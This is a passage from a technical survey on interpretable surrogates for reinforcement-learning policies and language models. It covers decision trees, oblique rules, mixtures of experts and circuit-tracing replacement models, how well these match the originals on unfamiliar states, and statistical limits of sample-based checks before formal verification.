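A better-designed tree might need fewer leaves, and a real policy may visit few states near the boundary, which would make mistakes there rarer. The tree size needed also depends on how many variables the boundary uses, which can be far fewer than the network receives. For example, the program that Verma and colleagues found for controlling acceleration in racing used two of 29 sensors.

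*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) measures how a decision tree grows when it has to approximate a diagonal boundary in steps. An agent starts anywhere in a square grid and has to leave it quickly. The best policy is to go left from cells below a diagonal and right from cells above it. VIPER's tree needed 9 nodes on a 5-by-5 grid and 21 on a 10-by-10 grid, while a model that could test a weighted sum of the coordinates needed 3 nodes at every size. With two coordinates, even the 21-node tree is readable.

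### Features that leave something out

Now suppose that a surrogate for cart-pole receives the cart's position and the pole's angle but neither velocity. The pole leans 3 degrees to the right. In 70% of such states it is still falling, and the network pushes right. In the other 30% it is already swinging back, and the network pushes left. The surrogate has the same inputs in both cases, so it can agree with the network at most 70% of the time. In general, if $\phi(s)$ stands for the features that the surrogate receives, the highest fidelity any deterministic surrogate can reach is

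$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a P\bigl(\pi^*(s)=a\mid\phi(s)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Changing a surrogate's form or size cannot recover information that its input features leave out. If the network acts differently in two states with identical features, the features have lost information that the network uses. If researchers find no such pair, they can fit a large, uninterpretable model to the same features. If that model matches the network on new states, the features contain enough information, and the small surrogate falls short because of its form or size. If it doesn't match, the features are more likely the cause, though the fitting may have gone wrong.

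The 16 unnamed features behind Qian and Zhao's Atari surrogates are hard to interpret and could also have this fault. Better features can make a large difference. In a drone study described in a later section, engineered features raised fidelity from 78.2% to 97.9%.

### Oblique rules

Oblique splits, which divide the data using a weighted sum of readings, remove the staircase but are harder to find. An algorithm splitting on one reading can try every useful threshold, since there are at most as many as there are data points. The number of ways to divide the same points with a weighted sum grows exponentially with the number of readings.

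Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, search for such splits in networks with continuous actions, such as the force on a joint. Two continuous actions are almost never exactly equal, so they measure agreement by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the surrogate's action and the network's. Their method has four stages:

1. Run the network, group the states it visits into clusters, and draw new states at random around the cluster centres. Label each new state with the network's action. The clustering keeps the most common states from dominating the fit.
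2. Divide the states with an oblique split. The algorithm passes many candidate boundaries through randomly chosen states, keeps the best, and refines it with an evolutionary search if the error is still too high. It repeats this within each part.
3. In each leaf, fit a linear formula for every action dimension and drop the terms that contribute little.
4. Merge neighbouring leaves where one formula does nearly as well as two, and simplify the conditions that lead to them.

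The quality of a split is the error that remains after fitting separate formulas on its two sides $L$ and $R$, with $N$ states in total:

$$\ell(w,b)=\frac{|L|}{N}\,\mathrm{MSE}_L+\frac{|R|}{N}\,\mathrm{MSE}_R.$$

The researchers then repeat the fit in a DAgger loop, adding only the states where the surrogate deviates strongly from the network.

For a continuous version of MountainCar, the result is two rules that set the acceleration from the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$. If any of three linear conditions holds, the acceleration is $0.8x+0.4$. Otherwise it is $0.6x-0.5v-0.9$. These rules achieve the same return as the network. They are short, but a reader still has to work out the three conditions to know which formula applies.

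Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine control tasks, the largest of which, half-cheetah, has 17 state and 6 action dimensions. Its returns were at least as high as those of ordinary trees and two other rule-learning methods on almost every task, usually with a smaller model. The exception was half-cheetah, where Cubist, which also puts linear formulas in its leaves but tests one feature at a time, had a slightly higher return with a larger model, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ordinary trees sometimes failed to reach 75% of the network's return. As with fidelity, a lower error did not always lead to a higher return.

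The search makes ORCAID much slower than an ordinary tree. On half-cheetah, it needed about 30 minutes, compared with 15 seconds for the tree. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues expect that, with more than 17 state dimensions, ORCAID may need feature selection or another way to reduce the number of inputs, which could bring back the problem of lost information.

Nobody has tested whether people find the ORCAID rules easier to read than trees of comparable performance. Six language models rated the surrogates on 15 questions and generally preferred ORCAID to those trees. However, user studies reviewed in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* found that people understood ordinary trees more easily than oblique trees or linear formulas. These results could both hold if a small set of oblique rules is easier to read than a very large ordinary tree.

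The rules have one use that doesn't require anyone to read them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored a rule along one or more axes and let it override the network in the mirrored region. If the return rises, the network was handling that region badly. On half-cheetah, 14% of the attempts improved the network, by at most 2.9%. This is evidence about the network itself because the researchers measured the change in its performance.

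### Mixtures of trees and programs

MoËT, short for mixture of expert trees, combines oblique boundaries with ordinary trees. A gate divides the state space among several trees, which Vasic and colleagues call experts. For each tree $i$, the gate computes a weighted sum of the readings, $\theta_i\cdot x$, and converts these sums into shares the way logistic regression converts weighted sums into action probabilities. MoËT's action probabilities are the average of the trees' probabilities, weighted by those shares. Training alternates between fitting each tree to all the data, with more weight on the states for which it is currently responsible, and adjusting the gate to give more responsibility to the trees that predict best in each region.

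In this soft version, every tree can contribute to a decision, so a reader can't trace the decision along a single path. A hard version uses only the tree with the largest $\theta_i\cdot x$. A reader can then trace each decision by comparing the weighted sums and following one path through the selected tree.

For cart-pole, the best mixtures had two trees with no tests at all, so the gate did all the work. The hard version amounts to one line:

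```
if 2.18*position + 7.22*velocity + 20.64*angle + 25.33*angular_velocity > -1:
    push right
else:
    push left
```

In cart-pole, a linear surrogate had a fidelity of over 99%, while the best VIPER tree, with a depth of 6, had a fidelity of 97%. Both earned the full return of 200. The network's decision boundary is close to a plane, and the tree used its extra tests to approximate that plane in steps.

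In LunarLander, the best hard mixture achieved a return of over 260, compared with about 215 for the best VIPER tree and 190.9 for the network. As with SILVER in MountainCar, the higher returns suggest that the surrogates behave differently from the network. Vasic and colleagues selected these surrogates from many candidates, but the surrogates kept most of their advantage when rerun.

Adding trees to the mixture means there are more gate weights to read and proofs take longer. Verifying a cart-pole mixture took at most 11.7 seconds with two trees and at most 336 seconds with eight. Vasic and colleagues don't focus on readability and claim it only for small models with few features.

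Programs can express relations that are awkward for both trees and weighted sums. For parity, a program can count the ones and check whether the total is odd, which takes one line for any number of bits. The right program is hard to find, however, because every added operation multiplies the number of candidates. Verma and colleagues used a guided search to find their cart-pole program, and it still scored below the pass mark. A policy may therefore have a readable program that no practical method can find.

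### Measuring readability without human judges

Counting nodes is a poor way to compare different kinds of surrogate. A person reads only one path of a tree to work out an action but has to use every weight in a linear rule. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* instead uses the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

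Both depend heavily on how someone writes the code, so the study first rewrites every policy as plain Python, with each multiplication and comparison spelled out, and runs them all on the same type of processor. Without this step, policies of the same kind got nearly the same score even when one had many times more parameters than another.

The study fitted about 40,000 surrogates to existing networks in 16 environments. The surrogates included linear rules, ordinary and oblique trees, and very small neural networks. Judging readability by time favored trees over small networks, but judging it by size could favor a small network over a tree with a similar number of parameters. Which kind is more readable therefore depends on whether someone wants to follow one decision or the whole policy.

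The best compromise between readability and return also varied by task. It was a small neural network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong. Simpler policies didn't always get lower returns, and in Pong only fairly simple policies solved the game. In Seaquest, an Atari game that the study describes with 180 numbers, no surrogate reached the required score.

The study then trained a statistical model to predict how readable the good surrogates would be from facts about each environment. The number of state dimensions was the most important predictor of size and by far the most important predictor of decision time. This fits the staircase argument but is weak evidence for it, because there are only 16 environments and most of those with very many dimensions are Atari games, which differ from the control tasks in other ways too.

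The measurements don't capture whether a reader can understand what is being tested. A test on "feature 13" takes the same time and nearly the same space as a test on the pole's angle, but only the pole's angle means anything to a reader. The study checks its measurements against the conclusions of earlier user studies and did not run a new one.

Small surrogates often match the network's return. In the study's classic control group, which includes cart-pole, MountainCar and LunarLander, they almost always did. Surrogates for simulated robots and Atari games fell short of their networks on average, but some fairly readable policies for half-cheetah (17 state dimensions) and Pong (20) passed the study's threshold for a solution, which can be lower than the network's score. A network's large size is therefore not evidence that its policy is complicated, since the cart-pole network learned something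 close to one weighted sum.

### Is imitation at fault?

Many of these failures may come from copying a network rather than from the limits of trees. The network was trained without regard for what a small tree can express, so it may have details that the task doesn't require. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) argue in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that a tree fitted to such a network can be much larger than necessary, or much worse than the best tree of the same size.

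PotholeWorld is a driving task that shows how a shallow decision tree that copies a network can do worse than the best tree of the same size. The slow lane is clear, while the two faster lanes have potholes at scattered positions. A network can learn where all the potholes are and change lanes to avoid them. A shallow tree that copies the network doesn't have enough tests for all the positions, so it drives into some of the potholes. The best shallow tree would stay in the slow lane.

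Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) give an even smaller case in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*. Four cells form a square, and the goal is at the bottom right. A tree with a single test solves the task by going right from the left-hand cells and down from the right-hand ones. Once the agent is at the goal, every action earns the same reward. If the copied policy goes left there, it uses three actions, and a single-test tree can't reproduce it because it has only two leaves. When the training algorithm broke ties in a fixed order, it usually produced this policy, and VIPER often missed the best tree, but with random tie-breaking VIPER found it almost every time.

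The objection is sound for a replacement, but an explanation of the network has to include its odd choice at the goal.

### Training trees directly on reward

Topin and colleagues derive a decision tree from an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The standard formal model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transitions and rewards. Their iterative bounding MDP adds lower and upper bounds for each feature, which record what the agent has found out so far, and actions that test a feature against a value. A test narrows the bounds without changing the real state, while an ordinary action changes the real state and resets the bounds.

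In the four-cell task, both coordinates run from 0 to 2. The agent starts at $(0.5, 1.5)$, but its policy receives only the bounds, $0\le x\le2$ and $0\le y\le2$. The policy first tests whether $x\le1$. This is true, so the bounds on $x$ become 0 and 1, and the policy moves the agent right. The bounds then reset and the process repeats. Because the policy depends only on the bounds, its tests and actions form a decision tree, which an algorithm can write out exactly. Each test also carries a reward $\zeta$, normally a small penalty that discourages large trees.

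A neural network can learn this policy, since the tree completely replaces it afterwards. During training, a second network that receives the full state helps estimate future rewards, and the researchers discard it at the end.

Topin and colleagues compared three versions of the direct method with VIPER. In cart-pole, with trees of depth two, the three versions averaged between 198.7 and 200, and VIPER averaged 200. In an item-crafting task, the direct method's trees had an average depth of about 4 and VIPER's about 6, with nearly the same return. In PotholeWorld, the direct method got a higher return at a fixed depth because it learned to use the slow lane when the tree was too shallow to avoid the potholes.

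Kohler and colleagues explain that the method is nevertheless unreliable because a policy that receives only the bounds acts on partial information. Before the first test, the bounds are the same in every state, so the policy has to treat all states alike. The value of an action at that point depends on how often the agent is in each real state, which depends on the rest of the policy. When the algorithm improves its choice for one set of bounds, it can therefore change the value of its choices for all the others. Finding the best fixed policy of this kind is NP-hard even when the transitions and rewards are fully known, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

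They measured the effect in a version of the four-cell task where each test uses up a time step, so a tree with tests is best only if the agent earns a positive reward for testing. At $\zeta=0.5$, their formulas give a value of about 74 for the best one-test tree and about 50 for a tree that always takes the same action. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns Q-values by trial and error, nevertheless returned a tree with no tests in almost all of 100 runs.

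Across a wide range of settings, one algorithm found the best tree 3% of the time. The same algorithm found an optimal policy about 50% of the time when the policy could use the full state. Algorithms that, like Topin's, use the full state during training did somewhat better but still failed often.

A control experiment supports this explanation. Kohler and colleagues changed the task so that the next state was random whatever the agent did, as when a program classifies one unrelated example after another. The policy then had no effect on how often each state occurred, and the same algorithms consistently found the best tree. The difficulty in the original task therefore comes from the hidden state rather than from the use of trees.

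Kohler and colleagues also reran the cart-pole experiment with trees of depth two. The best settings averaged 139 out of 200 with one learning algorithm and 53 with another, far below the original results. A typical tree from imitation scored 185, and the best scored 200. Some direct runs produced good trees, but the most common results were trees that always pushed the same way or kept testing without ever acting. Topin and colleagues describe limiting the depth by making further tests unavailable after a set number in a row. Because a standard MDP allows every action in every state, Kohler and colleagues instead tried ending the episode or subtracting reward after too many tests. This difference may explain part of the gap. The rerun and the tie-breaking example are in supplementary material that peer reviewers did not necessarily check.

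They advise researchers to keep using imitation, or to fix the tree's shape in advance and adjust its tests by gradient descent, as Silva et al. and Vos and Verwer do. A fixed shape avoids the hidden-state problem, but researchers have to guess how large the tree should be. A tree that is too small can't represent a good policy, and researchers have to prune one that is too large.

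## Whether agreement holds on new states

A fidelity score applies only to the states on which it was measured, and anyone who uses the surrogate will meet other states. This raises three questions. Does the surrogate match the network on new states of the same kind? Does it match on out-of-distribution states, meaning states unlike those used to fit and score it? Does either the surrogate or the network act well on those states?

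### Two rules that agree until a lamp fails

A hypothetical warehouse robot receives two readings, one from a sensor and one from a warning lamp. The sensor reads 1 when something blocks the path, and the lamp turns on when the sensor reads 1. The network has learned to stop when the sensor reads 1, while the surrogate's rule is to stop when the lamp is on.

| Sensor | Lamp | Network | Surrogate |
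|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | go | go |
| 1 | 1 | stop | stop |
| 0 | 1 | go | stop |
| 1 | 0 | stop | go |

While the lamp works, the two readings are always equal, so both rules give the same action and fidelity is 100% on the original recordings. If a mechanic then wires the lamp backwards, the readings always differ and fidelity drops to zero. More recordings with a working lamp would not have revealed the problem, because fidelity would have been 100% on those too.

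Agreement is also weak evidence of good behaviour. Suppose the network had learned to follow the lamp and the surrogate followed the sensor. Fidelity would be the same as before, but if the lamp were wired backwards, the network would drive into obstacles while the surrogate stopped in time. If both followed the lamp, they would agree in every state and both would hit obstacles.

In practice, only some of the states a surrogate meets are unfamiliar. If they make up a share $q$ of the total, overall fidelity is

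$$F=(1-q)\,F_{\text{familiar}}+q\,F_{\text{unfamiliar}}.$$

A surrogate with 99% fidelity on familiar states could have an overall fidelity anywhere from 89.1% to 99.1% when one state in ten is unfamiliar. Only information about the unfamiliar states can narrow that range.

### Fresh episodes of Atari games

In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) tested decision trees on new episodes of 13 games. Their networks used Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. They split each frame into sprites (patches of adjacent pixels with the same colour) and gave the trees the sprites' positions and velocities.

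They recorded 25 episodes, each starting with a different number of idle actions, from 0 to 24. They scored the trees by repeatedly fitting them to four fifths of these recordings and testing them on the rest. They then recorded five new episodes with 25 to 29 idle actions. The table shows fidelity in some of the games.

| Game | Held-out part of the recordings | New episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 92.3% | 98.2% |
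| Space Invaders | 78.9% | 99.5% |
| Pong | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Demon Attack | 87.7% | 67.8% |
| Boxing | 74.1% | 58.0% |

In 11 of the 13 games, fidelity was higher on the new episodes than on the earlier ones, or within a percentage point. The two large drops came in games whose sprites are too complicated for the method. Sieusahai and Guzdial suspect that the Boxing tree lacked features for the relative positions of objects. A tree that tests one position at a time has trouble comparing positions, as the diagonal boundary showed.

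Starting with a few more idle actions is a mild change, and the networks had trained with starts of this kind. In a second version of the experiment, the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which made the episodes more varied. Fidelity then fell from 91.2% on held-out recordings to 66.9% on new episodes in Asterix, but rose from 73.9% to 82.4% in Star Gunner.

Sieusahai and Guzdial also tested whether the surrogate and the network rely on the same objects, using an ensemble of 100 trees instead of a single tree. They replaced the features of the sprites with the highest Shapley values with values from other states. Out of up to 800 altered states, they kept the one that most weakened the ensemble's original prediction, without using the network to choose it. When given the selected states, the network changed its action in 72% of cases on average, from 40.6% in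 Asterix to 94.6% in Ms Pacman.

They take this as a sign that the two models' decisions align strongly. But they report no comparison with swaps of unimportant sprites, and a network that reacts to any strange picture would also score highly. A network can also change its action without changing to the one the surrogate predicts. The test therefore gives some evidence about which objects matter to the network, but very little about how well the surrogate matches it in the altered states.

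### Simplified networks on unfamiliar brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) used an artificial task in which they could control exactly what was new. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested at most 10 deep. After `([]{`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `}`. To predict the right closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. They scored it on closing brackets at least 10 positions after the brackets they close.

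The network has two layers, each with an attention step. At every position, attention compares a query vector with a key vector from each position up to that point and takes most of its information from the positions that match best. The vectors suggest that the first layer works out how deeply each position is nested, and that the second uses this depth to find the matching bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

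- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which the queries and keys vary most. They computed these from 1,000 training strings, kept only the first few directions and discarded the rest.
- Clustering sorts the same vectors into groups. They replaced each query and key with the centre of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the single best match. It needs no data.

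The rest of the network stayed the same, so each simplified version was a surrogate that could run alongside the original. They compared the two on sets of 20,000 strings. A string's structure is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type, so `([])[]` and `{()}()` have the same structure.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | SVD and clustering | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
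| Familiar structures | perfect | close match | close match |
| New structures | nearly perfect | weaker match | close match |
| Greater depths | about 75% | weaker match | weaker match, slightly more accurate than the original |

On familiar structures, four SVD dimensions were enough for simplified versions of the model to agree with nearly 100% of the original model's predictions. On new structures, the original model still made almost no mistakes, but the simplified versions' predictions differed considerably from its own.

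The surrogate's errors suggest why. A bracket and its partner always have an even number of symbols between them, so it helps to know whether a position's depth is odd or even. The simplified vectors keep this distinction but blur the exact depth, and the surrogate tends to pick a bracket that is off by an even number of positions. Knowing only odd or even may be enough in easier, familiar strings. At depths 11 and 12, an eight-dimensional version did poorly on cases that the original got right. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network may represent greater depths partly in directions that SVD drops because those directions hardly matter in shallower strings.

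One-hot attention errs in the opposite direction. In very deep strings, the original network often gives the most attention to the correct bracket but also gives some to others, which can make its prediction wrong. One-hot attention removes the attention to other brackets, so it performs slightly better than the network. Using it to predict the network's accuracy would therefore give too high an estimate.

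This is a problem for anyone who studies a simplified model to predict how the original will behave in unfamiliar situations. Both the SVD version and the one-hot version are excellent surrogates on familiar strings, but the SVD version wrongly predicts failures on new structures, and the one-hot version wrongly predicts successes at greater depths. The scores on familiar strings don't show which kind of error to expect. One successful test on new inputs doesn't establish that a surrogate is reliable on others either, since one-hot attention matched the network on new structures and diverged only at new depths.

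Friedman and colleagues point out that fitting the simplification to more varied data might help in some cases. But SVD keeps whatever varies most, and a feature that accounts for little of the variation can still be important for unfamiliar inputs. SVD could drop such a feature even if the data included it.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. These had trained on Java functions, and simplifying their attention changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. For names that had appeared earlier in the function, simplifying one attention component reduced agreement to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no such gap, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues to the right bracket. All these models are small, and the researchers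 simplified only one component at a time.

### Replacement models for language models

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic have since replaced a much larger part of a language model (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Besides attention, each layer of such a model usually has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes every position separately. They trained a second model, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs. It builds these outputs from millions of features, only a small number of which are active at a time. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as "the next word completes an acronym". Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model, a surrogate that predicts text.

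Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models for a language model with 18 layers. The largest had 10 million features and chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because they kept only those that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure is not comparable with a tree's 90% agreement in Pong.

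Part of the difficulty is that errors accumulate. The transcoder was trained on the original model's internal values, but inside the replacement model each layer receives values that earlier layers have already distorted. Surrogate policies have the same problem when they act, because their earlier errors affect which states they reach later.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that this model adds the error back to each reconstruction, which preserves the original MLP outputs. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder gives 7, the model adds an error term of 3. Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values.

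The local model matches the original exactly only because it includes error terms that make up the difference. If the original outputs 10, a useless transcoder that always outputs 0 would get an error term of 10 and match just as well. The match also holds only for the prompt the local model was built for, since another prompt needs different error terms, and computing them requires running the original.

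The share of the computation that runs through the error terms is more informative. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, it refused. Almost everything their method found at the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. They note that the prompt is rather unlike typical ones, on which the transcoder works better. The large error terms at least show where the surrogate fails, whereas a decision tree gives no such signal unless someone runs the network alongside it.

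An exact match on one prompt also does not show whether the two models would react alike to a change. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same internal changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers.

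Ameisen and colleagues write that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function and have large errors elsewhere. They hope to reduce this risk by training on broad data and by matching every layer instead of only the final output. Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. A successful replication shows that other people can build and use these models, but finding out whether a particular one matches its original on unfamiliar prompts requires testing it on such prompts.

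### Trees that cover only the near future

A surrogate can also become more accurate by covering fewer states. In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) build a tree for the current state only. Each node is an action, unlike in an ordinary decision tree, and a path from the root is a sequence of actions the policy may take next.

They build the tree by running many copies of the environment from the current state, applying the policy's action and grouping the copies by the action the policy would take next. If there are too many groups, they merge the rarer ones into the groups where the substitute action reduces performance least. They then repeat this for each group and stop extending a branch when it contains too few copies. The tree shows what the policy will probably do over the next few steps and how likely each branch is.

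In a simple grid world, trees with a maximum depth of 3 earned 1.3% less than the original policy, and those with a maximum depth of 10 earned 4.4% less. Shallow trees did better partly because they return control to the original policy sooner. A tree with only a root would perform as well as the original policy but would show only the next action. The original policy here was a table of computed values, but the method works for any policy.

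The trees' loss also grew as moves failed more often, presumably because a small tree can't represent all the possible futures. The loss was zero when every move succeeded, 4.4% when 90% did, and 8.0% when 70% did.

Mern and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose the order in which cities start vaccination during an epidemic. Their trees scored 1.6% worse than the network, while a LIME surrogate scored 23.0% worse. LIME fits its model to arbitrary variations of the current state, many of which could never follow from it, whereas the tree covers only states that can.

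But the tree didn't achieve this result alone, because in states that the simulations never reached, the network still chooses among the actions at that point in the tree. The scores also measure return, not how closely the tree matches the network.

### Networks that are harder to imitate

How well a surrogate plays may also depend on the network it copies. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard trained two networks for each of three tasks. The networks in each pair played about equally well, but one was more robust, meaning that it took more random noise in its Q-values to make its play worse. Green and Sheppard then fitted trees that predict Q-values with a linear formula in each leaf.

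In cart-pole, both networks reached the full return of 500. The trees that copied the less robust network scored between 15 and 19, no better than random play at 21. Those that copied the more robust one scored between 54 and 75, which is better but still far below the network's return. In MountainCar, trees for the less robust network never got the car out of the valley. Trees for the more robust one scored around −154, compared with −141 for the network. Results were mixed in a third task, swinging a jointed chain up to a target height.

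Closer Q-values didn't mean better play. In MountainCar, the useless trees had median errors between 131 and 158, while the good trees had median errors between 462 and 497. Green and Sheppard infer that the tree's actions lead to states for which the less robust network has no reliable policy. If they are right, VIPER's labels for the states its tree reaches help only when the network has a reliable policy for those states. They suggest training the network further on those states before fitting another tree.

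A simpler explanation is also possible. If a network's Q-values for different actions are far apart, it takes a lot of noise to change which action has the highest value, so the network counts as robust by this measure. The same gap lets a tree copy the values inaccurately and still pick the right action, which would make the larger errors of the good trees harmless. The study has only two networks per task, so it can't separate the two explanations.

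### Do programs generalise better than networks?

Some researchers favour programs because simple rules seem to work better than networks in new situations. For example, Verma and colleagues' racing program finished four new tracks on which the network crashed.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, doubt that the program finished because it was a program. It also drove more slowly, which makes sharp turns easier. To test this, they trained new networks with the reward

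$$\beta V\cos\theta-|V\sin\theta|-V|d|,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used $\beta=1$. If the car points straight ahead at $d=0.6$, each unit of speed then earns 0.4. With $\beta=0.5$ it costs 0.1, so the network learns to slow down when it can't stay near the centre.

| Track | Program | Networks, $\beta=1$ | Networks, $\beta=0.5$ | Finished, $\beta=0.5$ |
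|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

Only networks that could complete their training track were tested on the new ones, and most of those finished, so networks can generalise in this task. They were still less dependable than the programs, since more than half never learned their training track and a few of the rest crashed on G-Track-2 or E-Road, even though they drove more slowly than the program. Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture that the programs would stop generalising if they drove as fast as the original networks, but they didn't test this.

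In Karel, a set of tasks for a robot on a grid, the difference came from what the policies could observe. The programs sensed only the cells around the robot, while one of the original networks received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view plus the robot's last action, which distinguishes, for instance, going up a staircase from going down it. They trained the network on 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 grids and tested it on 100 by 100 grids. The table gives average returns on small and large grids, with 1 as the maximum.

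| Task | Programs | Network, whole grid | Network, local view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

With a local view, the network did at least as well as the programs in every task. A rule such as "follow the wall on the right" works in a maze of any size, and a robot that sees only neighbouring cells sees much the same things in a large maze as in a small one. Whether a state is unfamiliar therefore depends partly on the features a model receives.

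Results on the third benchmark, getting a car out of a parking space, don't clearly favour either the programs or the networks. Training used gaps of 12 to 13.5 units, and testing used tighter gaps of 11 to 12. The programs' success rate fell from 26% in training to 16% in testing, and the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, but none of the 15 networks did.

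Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage where a task needs an organised memory, such as a list of places still to explore. They built a maze with few walls, so that following a wall no longer works, and had a language model write and improve candidate programs. After 21 rounds, the model produced breadth-first search, a standard method that explores nearby cells before more distant ones. This program solved every test maze, including those of 100 by 100, while networks with a learned memory averaged about 0.1 even on the small ones. However, the result comes from a single run, and breadth-first search requires the agent to jump between distant cells, which a robot in a real maze can't do.

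## Consistency checks and formal verification

Running more episodes can reveal a disagreement between a surrogate and its network, but it can't rule one out in states that nobody has tried. Ruling it out takes a proof. A consistency check tests a claim $\varphi$, such as "both models choose the same action", on finitely many sampled states $s_1,\dots,s_n$. Formal verification proves the claim for every state in a declared domain $D$:

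$$\forall s\in D:\ \varphi(s).$$

Trying every case is a proof when the domain is small and finite, such as the four settings of two switches. A range of angles and speeds has far too many values to try them all.

### Meanings of "consistency"

Researchers use the word "consistency" for several different things. Often it means agreement with the network, which is what fidelity measures.

Consistency can also mean that repeated explanations agree. If researchers fit a decision tree to each of two sets of episodes from the same network and get nearly the same tree, their method is stable. Stability is not evidence of fidelity, because a method that always returns "push right", regardless of what the network does, is also stable.

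Consistency can also mean compliance with a stated property. Verma and colleagues check a policy's consistency with correctness properties by proving that the policy satisfies them. Some properties relate a model's outputs on different inputs, as in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). For example, if a model gives an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2035, at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong.

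A surrogate can do well in one sense and badly in another, for example by copying an unsafe network perfectly.

### What a clean sample supports

Suppose researchers compare a surrogate with its network in $n$ states and find no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is $p$ and the states are independent, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

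$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume a technique is safe because it has not yet gone wrong. Notes from the University of York use 2.5% instead of 5%, as for a two-sided interval, which raises the bound to about $3.7/n$.

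If the surrogate agrees with the policy on all 20,000 tested states, the bound on disagreement is 0.015% per state. A 200-step cart-pole episode contains 200 chances to disagree, so up to 3% of episodes could include a disagreement. This figure still holds if the surrogate controls the cart, because the two models produce the same episode until they first disagree. The bound doesn't limit how badly the episode can go after that.

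The bound applies only to the distribution the sample came from, so it would have given no warning about the warehouse robot's miswired lamp.

The rule also requires independent trials with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out, but successive states of an episode are not independent. Suppose the 20,000 states come from 100 episodes, and the surrogate disagrees with the network throughout 2% of episodes, those where the cart starts unusually fast. The disagreement rate is 2% per state, and 20,000 independent states would almost certainly reveal it. But 100 episodes have a 13% chance of including no fast start. Counting episodes is safer. One hundred independent episodes without a disagreement support the claim that at most about 3% of episodes contain one. The rate per state could also be as high as 3%, which is 200 times the earlier bound.

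Rare faults are hard to find by sampling, even when the states are independent. If a fault affects one state in a million, 20,000 samples have a 98% chance of missing it, and lowering the upper bound on the fault rate to one in a million takes three million states without a fault. If someone chooses inputs to cause a failure, it hardly matters how rare those inputs are in ordinary use.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) discusses an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose earlier certification had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those encounters were independent and free of failures, they would bound the failure rate for similar encounters at two in a million. Katz and colleagues consider such testing insufficient for a neural network because its inputs vary continuously and faulty behaviour can lie between the tested points.

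### Turning a property into a solver query

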